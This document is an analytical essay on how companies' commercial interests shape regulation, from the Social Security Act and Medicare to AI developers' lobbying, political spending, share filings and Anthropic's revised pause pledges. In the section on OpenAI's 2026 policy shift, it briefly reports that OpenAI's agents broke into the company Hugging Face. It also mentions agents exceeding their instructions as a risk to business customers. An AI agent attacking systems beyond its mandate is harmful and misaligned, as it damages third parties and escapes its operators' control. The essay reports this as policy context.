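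Their most striking evidence is what Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers, told a private group of employers in October 1934. He complained that the businessmen on a government advisory council were inclined to "support something which they themselves don't believe in" because they thought they couldn't stop unemployment insurance. But Lund was describing other people's motives and disagreed with their tactics, so he may have exaggerated how many secretly shared his view. Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, who sat on a different council that advised Roosevelt's officials on the Act, had less reason to play down business support. He estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like the Act.

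Hacker and Pierson also checked whether employers got the specific changes they asked for. Groups of employers made three visible attempts to change the bill, seeking a form of unemployment insurance that might have allowed more federal control, contributions from workers as well as employers, and an exemption from old-age insurance for firms with their own pension plans. All three attempts failed, although the Senate adopted the exemption before giving way to Roosevelt and the House.

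Their case also draws on firms' pension costs, which are better evidence of what firms stood to gain than anyone's statements. If large firms gained by passing these costs to the state, the costs should have been substantial. But outside the railways, which were expected to get a separate scheme, private plans probably covered no more than 5% of the civilian workforce, and most offered little protection. A few very large companies may still have gained, but a broad business interest in the Act looks unlikely.

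Companies' approval of a law after it passes is poor evidence that they had an interest in it beforehand, because the law can change what they want. In 1939 a *Fortune* survey found that only 17.3% of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, while 24.3% wanted to keep it and most of the rest wanted to modify it. By then employers were redesigning their own pensions around the public one, and they could count the state's payments towards what they had promised their workers. An expansion of Social Security could therefore save them money, an interest the law had helped to create.

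Other scholars divide along similar lines. Walter Korpi's *Power Resources and Employer-Centered Approaches in Explanations of Welfare States* (2006) argues that employers have often opposed welfare expansion. Paster's review of the field, *Bringing Power Back In*, finds that since the 1990s researchers have moved from asking how much power business has to asking what it wants, and have neglected power as a result. Researchers need to ask both questions, because a company that is losing will ask for less than it wants. We can't interpret its requests without knowing how strong it was when it made them.

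### The Medicare letter

Broockman (2012), in *The "Problem of Preferences"*, proposes doing this by following the same organisation's statements through a change in its political prospects and checking whether the statements change too. His case is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for the elderly enacted in 1965.

Until late 1964, the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) and the US Chamber of Commerce opposed Medicare in any form. In September 1964, the NAM told its field staff to get businesses to contact every member of the House. The Democrats then won the November election in a landslide that put 69 new Democrats in the House and made some version of Medicare nearly certain to pass. Later that month, the NAM urged its members to back a voluntary insurance plan from John Byrnes, a Republican congressman friendly to business. In February 1965, an NAM official wrote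 to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan.

Swenson took this letter as a sign that business interests had shifted. Broockman disagrees. Each of the letter's five points compares Byrnes' plan with the government's bill, and none compares it with having no programme. He likens the letter to a patient's request for a less painful root canal, which doesn't mean that the patient would enjoy one. The dates also support him, because the cost of Medicare to a manufacturer can't have changed much between September and November, but the chance of stopping it had collapsed.

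Byrnes' papers indicate that his plan was also tactical, and the tactic failed badly. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee handling the bill, combined Byrnes' plan with the government's and a third scheme for the poor, and passed all three. This created a larger programme than anyone had expected in 1964. So a position can have large political effects even when it is insincere.

Companies' tactical positions can understate their support for regulation as well as exaggerate it. Broockman lists four common reasons for misstating a preference: to promote the least bad option that could pass, to gain access to negotiations, to shape the politics that will follow a law, and to win further concessions by pretending to be reluctant. Only the last leads companies to understate their support. As Swenson has pointed out, a company that would benefit from a law may complain about it in the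 hope of a better deal. We therefore can't correct for tactics by assuming that companies always like regulation less than they say.

Swenson raised a stronger objection about the same case in *Misrepresented Interests* (2018). He argues that scholars infer too confidently what businesses thought from the official positions of national business organisations, and wrongly dismiss evidence that some businesses supported moderate reform. Chapin (2019) agrees that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members.

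Broockman partly anticipated this, conceding that the two organisations may not have represented all businesses but citing an NAM poll from January 1965 in which members almost unanimously opposed Medicare. The poll is useful, but it covered only NAM members, and businesses that disagreed with the NAM may never have joined. On the whole, Broockman explains the letter better, but Swenson is right that neither the letter nor the NAM's earlier campaign shows what most companies wanted. Similarly, a trade group's statement is weak evidence of what any one AI developer wants, and so is a developer's endorsement of a safety bill that was going to pass anyway.

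### One company in several countries

Because interests are hard to measure, researchers can instead choose comparisons that should hold them roughly constant. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell in Europe and the United States. Each has one group of owners, one main product line and largely one research staff, so these can't explain any difference in how it treats the two markets. The most useful practices to compare are those a company can vary by market, such as when it launches a model and which functions it switches off.

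The weakness of this comparison is that developers carry out many safety practices once per model. They don't usually test for biological risks separately in each country, for example. If European law pushed a developer to test more thoroughly, American users would get the better-tested model too. In the invented example, a company that worked to A's standard of 1.4 everywhere would show no difference between the countries. A researcher might then conclude that A's law did nothing, when it could be responsible for most of that 1.4.

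A company's commercial interests can also vary between countries. A developer that sells mainly to banks in one country and to teenagers in another has different things to lose in each. Comparing its conduct in the two countries removes the effect of its owners but not of its local customers.

### One company before and after a law

A researcher can also compare a company's practices before and after the law changes in one country. Factors that stay the same over that period cannot account for the difference. In the invented example, practice in country A would have been 0.4 before regulation and 1.4 after it, which gives the correct effect of 1.0.

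This only works if demand stays the same. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.5 while the law was coming in, practice would reach 2.0, and the law would seem to have an effect of 1.6. This is a serious problem for frontier AI because the field changes so fast. Within a year of a new law, a developer may have a much more capable model, new customers and different rivals, any of which could change how much it tests.

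Researchers usually deal with this by subtracting the change at a similar company that the law didn't cover, a method called difference-in-differences. If demand rose by 0.3 for both companies, practice at the uncovered one would rise by 0.6. Subtracting that from the covered company's rise of 1.6 gives 1.0 again. But this method assumes that the two companies would have changed by the same amount without the law, and developers often don't. Meta rose in the AI Safety Index while xAI fell, so neither would have been a good comparison for the other. Uncovered companies are also scarce, because laws like the EU's AI Act apply to any company that sells in the market.

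Companies may also act before a law takes effect, as some did with their safety frameworks ahead of the American and EU deadlines. A researcher who starts measuring the day before the deadline would miss that change. Starting earlier captures it, but also brings in more events unrelated to the law.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim within a single case by checking dates, documents and testimony for the steps the claim implies. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named its best-known tests in 1997. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true. If it is missing, the claim is nearly ruled out, but finding it proves little. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but not finding it weakens the claim only slightly,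 because most true claims don't leave such clear evidence.

The difference is easy to see with probabilities. Suppose a researcher starts out 50% confident in a claim. These numbers are invented too:

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

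If California's S.B. 53 caused the leading developers to start writing safety frameworks, they must have decided to write them after they began to take the law seriously. But they had pledged to write them more than a year before California enacted it, so this causal claim fails a hoop test. The claim that the law stopped a company from dropping its framework would survive. A smoking gun for this second claim would be an internal memo in which executives agreed to abandon the framework and lawyers told them that the law forbade it.

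It isn't always obvious which kind of test a piece of evidence belongs to. Hacker and Pierson write that Swenson comes closest to a smoking gun with a remark by Edwin Witte, the chief architect of the Social Security Act, that violent opposition from either employers or labour would probably mean trouble later. But Witte said in the same statement that unemployment insurance could probably pass Congress "whether a single employer is for it or not", so the remark is weak support for Swenson.

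Failing to find a smoking gun is normally weak evidence against a claim. But Swenson claims that winning employers over was central to the reformers' planning, and historians have an unusually full record of that planning. If he were right, the idea should appear repeatedly in the reformers' papers. The lack of this evidence is closer to a failed hoop test, and it is a better argument against him than the lack of a single decisive quotation.

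Process tracing depends on records that someone has kept and released. Broockman could use President Johnson's recorded telephone calls, the minutes of closed committee sessions and the NAM's own files, but many of these became available only decades after Medicare passed. Most of the equivalent records for frontier AI are still inside the companies. Researchers see them when a lawsuit, a leak or a former employee discloses them. A company in a legal dispute is therefore more likely to have its memos exposed than one that did the same thing but avoided a dispute.

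## Whether developers' commercial interests are the same in every country

Companies that all want profit can gain or lose very different amounts from the same rule, such as a duty to let outsiders audit their models. The assumption that developers' commercial interests are the same in every country therefore has to be tested separately for each rule.

### Why the same rule costs companies different amounts

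A company's commercial interests in a country depend partly on how much it sells there. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a game between a government and the companies in its market. The government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade the rule, the government tolerates the evasion or enforces harder, and companies can finally leave the market. The game can end in no regulation, compliance, evasion by only some companies, or withdrawal from the market.

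An invented example shows why companies with the same aim choose differently. Suppose a rule costs €40 million a year to follow, and the fine for evading it is €300 million. Before the rule, company A makes €500 million a year in the country and company B makes €25 million.

| Choice | A's yearly profit (€m) | B's yearly profit (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 460 | −15 |
| Evade, with a 10% chance of the fine | 470 | −5 |
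| Evade, with a 20% chance of the fine | 440 | −35 |
| Leave the market | 0 | 0 |

Company A evades the rule if the chance of a fine is 10% and follows it if the chance is 20%, while Company B leaves the market in both cases. Lancieri and colleagues give real examples of withdrawal, such as Google and Meta pulling out of China rather than complying with its censorship laws. They also mention that Meta and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, delayed or avoided launching AI models in Europe. That case is harder to interpret because a company can also delay a launch to pressure a regulator.

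A company's size also affects its commercial interests, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs roughly the same lawyers and testers whether it has a thousand customers or a million. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) warns that large developers may therefore lobby for rules that keep smaller ones out. In the invented example, if three companies like B left and their customers moved to A, each group of customers would bring A €25 million of profit. A would then make €535 million after paying to comply, €35 million more than it made with no rule.

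Developers' commercial interests also depend on their products. Developers of open models can rarely meet a duty to monitor users, which probably helps explain why Meta, then the best-known American developer of such models, asked the EU to exempt open-source systems from parts of the AI Act.

Finally, a government can be a company's customer or patron. Mistral's sales pitch about sovereignty, for example, is more persuasive when the French state worries about depending on Americans. Some Chinese developers help write the rules. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek among the drafters of a voluntary national standard on the security of generative AI, and Alibaba among the drafters of a binding one on labelling AI-generated content. A company that helps draft a rule can make it cheaper to follow, and has little reason to campaign in public. The institute found no public position from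 DeepSeek or Z.ai on the main European and American laws, so comparisons of lobbying mostly cover Western companies.

### OpenAI in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento

OpenAI is useful to compare across countries because it has taken positions on many AI laws and changed several of them. On 16 May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that AI needed regulation and suggested that the government license the most capable models. That year OpenAI was also lobbying EU officials to weaken the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued that foundation models (general-purpose models that other products are built on) shouldn't face strict duties unless someone adapted them for a specific use. OpenAI also tried to delay transparency requirements and limit liability.

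OpenAI's contrasting statements on regulation in the US and Europe are weak evidence that its interests differed between the two places. A company that simply wanted to keep its current product free of new rules could have made both. The Senate wasn't about to pass anything, and a licence for the most capable models would mainly have applied to future systems. The EU's draft could have put duties on GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. The two governments differed more clearly in how close they were to passing a law.

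In 2024 OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor later vetoed. OpenAI objected to the bill's third-party evaluations and incident reporting, and said the bill could drive advanced research abroad. By March 2025 it was asking the White House for federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws. Its submission, signed by Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opens with a line about America's "global dominance" from President Trump's executive order. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) reported that the top AI companies more widely had moved from "begging for regulation" to confidence about the policies they needed to grow and beat China.

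This change was probably mostly tactical. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities cost about the same before and after Trump took office in January 2025, but a federal safety law had become less likely and the new administration was more sympathetic to blocking state laws. American manufacturers did something similar over Medicare, except that this time the election made regulation less likely. Tactics and commercial interests can't be fully separated, though, because a company that wants help from an administration has a commercial reason to please it.

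OpenAI changed its position again in 2026. In its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026), the company supported California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, three state laws or bills on frontier safety. On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements, including common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. He also endorsed four more California bills and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

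Lehane's article also says that OpenAI "has supported" S.B. 53. OpenAI did support the law in 2026, the year after it passed. For 2025, when the bill was before the legislature, the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from OpenAI on the bill itself. It did find a letter in which OpenAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to align California with federal and global rules, because a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

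OpenAI attributes the September change to a jump in what its models can do. In July its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and more incidents had come out since. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. All of these could have changed OpenAI's interests. A company whose agents have attacked another firm may need outside checks to reassure customers, and investors in a new stock may prefer settled rules to unpredictable ones. Attempts to block state laws had also failed in Congress, and some of those laws already existed, which changed what OpenAI could get but not its interests. These events happened too close together for their timing to show which ones caused the change.

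OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing the four California bills, since all of them had already passed the legislature and Newsom signed two the same day. Its support for independent audits in a Massachusetts bill is more informative, because that bill is still under consideration and OpenAI could have fought it. In 2024, third-party evaluation, which is roughly the same kind of duty, was one of OpenAI's reasons for opposing S.B. 1047. The change suggests that OpenAI now expects audits to cost less, or to be worth more, than it did two years earlier, though the evidence is only one provision in one state.

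According to NDTV, critics close to the White House say the big companies want rules that protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller rivals. This would be regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define as industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. OpenAI's proposal doesn't fit this charge well, because OpenAI wants the duties to cover only a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, leaving out start-ups, and says safety rules shouldn't become a way of restricting open weights. But the exemption doesn't fully answer the critics, because a challenger would come under the rules at about the time it became a serious threat.

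OpenAI's preference for a single set of American rules changed much less. In 2025 it wanted federal law to override state laws. In June 2026 it still wanted this for frontier safety, but only once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, and it accepted state laws until then. It had also become more willing to accept strict rules, provided that a single set eventually applied nationwide. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) simplified this position when it reported later that month that OpenAI thinks AI should be regulated "solely at the federal level".

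### Five American developers and the same laws

Comparing how several companies responded to the same law controls for differences between governments. The table shows what the Future of Life Institute recorded about five American developers up to late 2025 (Google DeepMind counts as American because its parent company is).

| Developer | EU AI Act, 2022–23 | S.B. 1047, 2024 | S.B. 53, 2025 | Federal preemption, 2025 |
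|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No information found | Cautious support after changes | Endorsed | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Sought weaker duties | Opposed | No stance on the bill | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Sought weaker duties | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Supported |
| Meta | Sought weaker duties and open-source exemptions | Opposed | No public stance | Supported |
| xAI | No information found | Elon Musk supported it | No public stance | No public stance |

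Google and Meta are the best evidence for the assumption that a developer's commercial interests are the same in every country. Both resisted strict duties in Brussels and California, and trade groups with ties to both companies opposed the RAISE Act in New York. Their arguments were nearly the same in each place. They said that strict rules would hold back innovation, and that regulation should focus on particular uses of AI or come from a higher level of government.

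If large developers benefit from rules whose fixed costs smaller ones can't afford, Google and Meta should have welcomed S.B. 1047, but they opposed it. They may have worried more about costs that grow with the business, such as liability for harm, or about delays from checks before release. They may also have expected to defeat the bill, and so had no reason to accept a rule that would hurt them, even if it hurt their rivals more.

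Anthropic and OpenAI both sold access to closed models, had their headquarters in the same city and competed for many of the same customers, yet they took different sides on S.B. 1047. The difference between open and closed models can't explain that. Part of the explanation is that they were judging somewhat different versions of the bill. Anthropic first asked for changes that softened it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" only after the company got some of them. Like the others, Anthropic wanted a milder bill than the original, but it stopped objecting sooner.

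A difference in positions also doesn't prove a difference in commercial interests. According to the Los Angeles Times, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI gave too little attention to safety. They may simply believe the risks are greater. Anthropic also markets itself as the careful company, so a law that makes care visible could help it win customers. Its support for S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53 fits both explanations, and its public statements can't show how much each contributed.

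The Future of Life Institute sees a shift in Anthropic's position too. When Anthropic endorsed S.B. 53, it said that frontier safety is "best addressed at the federal level", which the institute calls a departure from the company's earlier defence of state laws. The two positions seem compatible, since a company can prefer a federal law and still object to blocking state laws before a federal one exists.

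xAI is harder to interpret. Musk called his support for S.B. 1047 a "tough call" and said he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years. Later xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This isn't necessarily a reversal, because Colorado's law was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, while S.B. 1047 was about catastrophes. A commercial story is available for either choice, so it explains neither. As a challenger, xAI could gain from a law that slowed the leaders down, and it could also lose from one that was expensive to follow.

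Trade groups have been more consistent than their members. TechNet, which represents Google, opposed S.B. 53 partly because disclosures could expose trade secrets. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked the governors of New York and Connecticut to veto AI laws. CCIA also supports preemption, which it estimates would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI.

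By December 2026 the CCIA had softened its language. Its head, Matt Schruers, told a panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach, as Keith reports. Two weeks earlier, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act had announced that the bill would let stronger state laws survive. The CCIA's shift was probably tactical, since dealing with many different state laws was no cheaper for its members than before. *The Politics of AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2026) is right that there is "no single technology industry viewpoint" on state and federal rules.

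### Money in the 2026 elections

Statements are easy to make, so it helps to look at where companies and their executives spent money. In the 2026 midterms, they could donate to super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

The super PAC Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules over state ones, had raised $125 million by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times reports that $25 million came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million from a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to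 counter state regulation.

So money from the American AI industry went to both sides of the debate over regulation in the United States. Anthropic's donation of about $40 million makes it hard to argue that its support for regulation was only talk, though it's still unclear whether the company was seeking a commercial advantage or acting on its beliefs.

OpenAI's position is more confusing. On 3 June it endorsed the RAISE Act, New York's AI law, in its policy agenda. That same month the law's architect, Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary in which Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat him. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, and Brockman donated his own money, so the donation isn't strictly the company's position. But the people who own or run a company can see its interests differently from its policy department. Brockman later withdrew from a second $25 million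 donation after heavy pushback from staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

The November results did not clearly favour either side. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Campaign spending also did not reliably secure politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

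### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

All the companies in the table are American-owned, so testing whether interests differ by country also requires companies based elsewhere. The best case comes from the last months of negotiation over the AI Act in 2023, when the developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, lobbied their governments against binding duties on foundation models. In November the two governments, joined by Italy, proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. The final Act kept binding duties but gave open-source models some exemptions.

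Lancieri and colleagues treat Mistral as a case of partial regulatory capture. Circumstantial evidence supports this, including the close ties between Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and President Macron that a political scientist describes in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). But France and Germany also wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and they might have resisted the duties without being lobbied. To show that lobbying changed their position, we would need evidence that officials held a different view before the companies approached them.

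*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that Google and Microsoft, like the European companies, wanted the EU to regulate "downstream" companies, which build products on a model, instead of the model's developer. OpenAI made much the same argument about GPT-4. Developers on both sides of the Atlantic wanted regulation to fall on others, so their interests on this point were nearly identical.

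The European companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha had a different kind of influence from Google and Microsoft because they could go to governments that vote on EU law. Google and Microsoft were foreign companies in Brussels, and big technology companies also lobbied the US government, hoping it would put pressure on the EU. Mistral had the support of a president, even though it was a small company in an industry that spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, according to TechCentral.ie.

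Companies can also make similar requests for different reasons. Google had a lead to protect, while Mistral was trying to catch up with far less money, so a fixed cost that Google would hardly notice could have been a serious problem for Mistral. The open-source exemptions were worth much more to Mistral than to OpenAI, which sold closed models. Mistral also wants things from the EU that an American company wouldn't expect to get. In the spring of 2026, it presented a 22-point plan in Brussels for speeding up AI development in Europe.

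### What companies in different countries agree on

These cases involve a few famous companies, which might not be typical. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) provide the best larger sample in *AI regulation in the European Union*, published in *Business and Politics*. They used responses to a public consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, they kept 505 after excluding those from anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU. Companies or business associations submitted 201 of the 505.

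The questionnaire asked respondents to rate importance from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged the answers to six questions about worries, such as discrimination and danger to safety, into a score for concern. They averaged the answers to six more, about mandatory requirements such as human oversight and record-keeping, into a score for how strict the respondent wanted the law to be. They then compared types of organisation using regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with other factors.

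| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Preferred strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted the mildest law, but they still rated mandatory requirements as more than "important", with a score of 4.18. Technology companies seemed about 0.4 points less worried about AI than other businesses, though the evidence for this was weak. The two groups wanted roughly the same strictness (4.06 for technology companies and 4.22 for other businesses), and the difference could be due to chance.

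Tallberg and colleagues' comparison of countries is the result most relevant to the constant-interest assumption. They scored each country's commercial AI sector from 0 to 10, using measures such as the number of AI companies and start-up funding. Businesses in countries at the bottom of the scale had a predicted strictness score of about 4.4, compared with about 4.1 for those at the top. All of them were responding to the same plans for one European law, so differences in the proposal can't explain the gap. The gap fits the researchers' expectation that companies in stronger AI sectors have more to gain from a permissive European market.

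Companies' interests do seem to vary with their home country, but not by much. The 0.3-point difference is between countries with the weakest and strongest AI sectors, while the average business and the average non-governmental organisation are 0.54 points apart. Whether a respondent was a business was therefore a better guide to its answer than the strength of its country's AI sector.

The study predates ChatGPT, and only about a quarter of the businesses were in technology, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier developers. It also measures stated positions, and in 2020, before there was a draft law, a company lost nothing by telling the Commission that human oversight was very important. Three years later, when the European Parliament had adopted a specific text, about 150 executives signed an open letter calling for laxer rules. As with Altman's two messages in 2023, support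 was easier to give before anyone knew what the rules would require.

Even so, the study and the lobbying record show many of the same patterns. Companies nearly everywhere accept some regulation in principle and ask for flexible duties when an actual law is near. They want one set of rules instead of many, and developers would rather the duties fall on whoever uses their models. Anthropic is a partial exception, but it also asked for a less strict S.B. 1047. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI, in their submissions to the US government, both proposed federal capacity to assess powerful models and a partnership with industry on security. Developers usually want lighter duties for themselves, whichever country they are in.

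Developers differ in which duties matter to them commercially and how much they would give up to avoid them. Exemptions for open models were central for Mistral and close to irrelevant for OpenAI. OpenAI opposed audits in 2024 that it found acceptable in 2026. Not all of these differences are between countries, since the widest split over state laws is between American companies.

The bigger worry for comparisons between countries is that governments adapt their laws to the companies they have. Lancieri and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments compete by using AI rules to promote their national interests, while companies try to capture the rules or play one country off against another. France, for example, defended exemptions that suited Mistral. Lancieri and colleagues also argue that Trump's executive order of January 2025, which withdrew earlier safety measures,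 brought American policy closer to the industry's commercial interests. Their description of the United States as a low-regulation market is dated, because several states have since passed frontier laws and OpenAI now asks for a binding federal one. But if laws tend to follow the interests of local companies, the two will vary together, and a comparison that leaves out commercial interests will risk omitted-variable bias.

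## How commercial stakes and technical lead affect safety practice

Lobbying records show what companies want from governments, but not how they treat their own models. Comparing American developers is the best way to look for an effect of commercial interest on safety practice, because they operate under the same federal laws but behave very differently. Their conduct also changed a great deal in 2026. By the summer, four had weakened their pledges to pause dangerous work, and OpenAI then paused some of its training twice.

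### From commercial stake to safety practice

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it has to file an S-1, a document describing its business and the risks to it. Anthropic filed one in October 2026. The filing is a good source on what a developer could lose, since shareholders can sue if a company leaves out serious risks. It is a worse guide to how likely those risks are, because companies commonly list a wide range of them, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

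Some commercial risks give Anthropic a reason to be careful. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that failing to manage the safety of its models could damage its brand and finances, and that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing wave of wrongful-death claims against other developers, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. Business customers add to the pressure now that AI agents act on their behalf. A bank has to deal with the consequences if its agent exceeds its instructions, so it should be willing to pay for evidence that the agent won't.

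Reputation is a weaker incentive for safety than it seems, because developers partly share it. Anthropic says that an incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careful company therefore pays for its own safety measures but shares the benefit with its rivals, and it can still suffer when one of them is careless.

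Other commercial stakes discourage delay. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from xAI. The bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month. A two-week training pause would waste much less than the roughly $1.4 billion due for that period, because the same chips can serve customers. But investors also expect progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI.

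Suppose a company could cut the chance of a serious accident from 8% to 2% by delaying a model for two months to fix a flaw. An accident would cost the company $20 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, and would do another $100 billion of harm to people it never has to compensate. Delay therefore saves the company an average of $1.2 billion (6% of $20 billion). The cost of delay depends on how close its rivals are.

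| Situation | Cost of delay ($bn) | Expected loss avoided ($bn) | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are far behind | 0.6 | 1.2 | Delay |
| A rival is about to release | 2.0 | 1.2 | Release |
| A rival is about to release, but the company must pay for all harm | 2.0 | 7.2 | Delay |

The company has the same model with the same flaw in all three rows. Competition makes it release the model early, and full liability makes it wait again.

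Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model if something goes wrong. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Such an order can only work for a closed model. OpenAI delayed an open model in July 2025 because it wouldn't be able to undo the release. But developers of open models may have less commercial reason to be cautious, because a developer that earns nothing from downloads has no subscriptions to lose when someone misuses a copy.

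### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic and xAI face mostly the same laws, so law probably doesn't explain the wide gap between them in the AI Safety Index. It can't easily explain xAI's decline either. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026, and for the first time since the index began, the company did not return the survey.

One possible reason Anthropic and xAI differ in safety practice is that they have different customers. Anthropic competes mainly for businesses, while many people use xAI's Grok through the social network X and are unlikely to look for a system card first. But selling to consumers can't be enough to make a company careless, because ChatGPT also has a huge consumer audience and OpenAI tests its models far more thoroughly than xAI does.

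The companies also differ in how much they depend on a single product. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so a scandal over Grok threatens a smaller part of its business than a scandal over Claude would at Anthropic. SpaceX will also collect payments from Anthropic for computing, so it can profit from the AI boom even if Grok does badly. The companies' share filings fit this pattern, though page counts are a crude measure. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News. However, Google also has many other products, and Google DeepMind still came third in the index.

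Founders' priorities may matter more than either of these differences. thezvi concludes that Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, which limits what outside investors can demand. Elon Musk has similar power at SpaceX. If investors can't force either company to change, its safety practice depends heavily on what its founders want. Their public statements are a poor guide to this, since xAI lacks a strong safety programme despite Musk's long-standing support for AI regulation.

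### How pause pledges came to depend on competitors

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The pledge didn't depend on what anyone else was doing.

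Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced that pledge with conditional ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers three situations, all involving "highly capable" models or improvements in safeguards. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
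- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

These conditions don't cover the situation people worry about most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Version 3.4 of its policy, in force from July 2026, still includes the appendix on competitors.

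Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If it stopped development while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. This is a serious argument, but it also justifies what a company would do to protect its market share. In public, Anthropic gave more commercial reasons too. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor cites an executive who said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

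Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the pledge before keeping it would have meant losing ground, so we don't know whether the company would have kept it. As a new check, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body meant to represent its public mission) must both approve the published risk report if Anthropic defends a decision largely by arguing that rivals' models create similar risks anyway. It also committed to annual outside reviews of whether it follows the policy's procedures.

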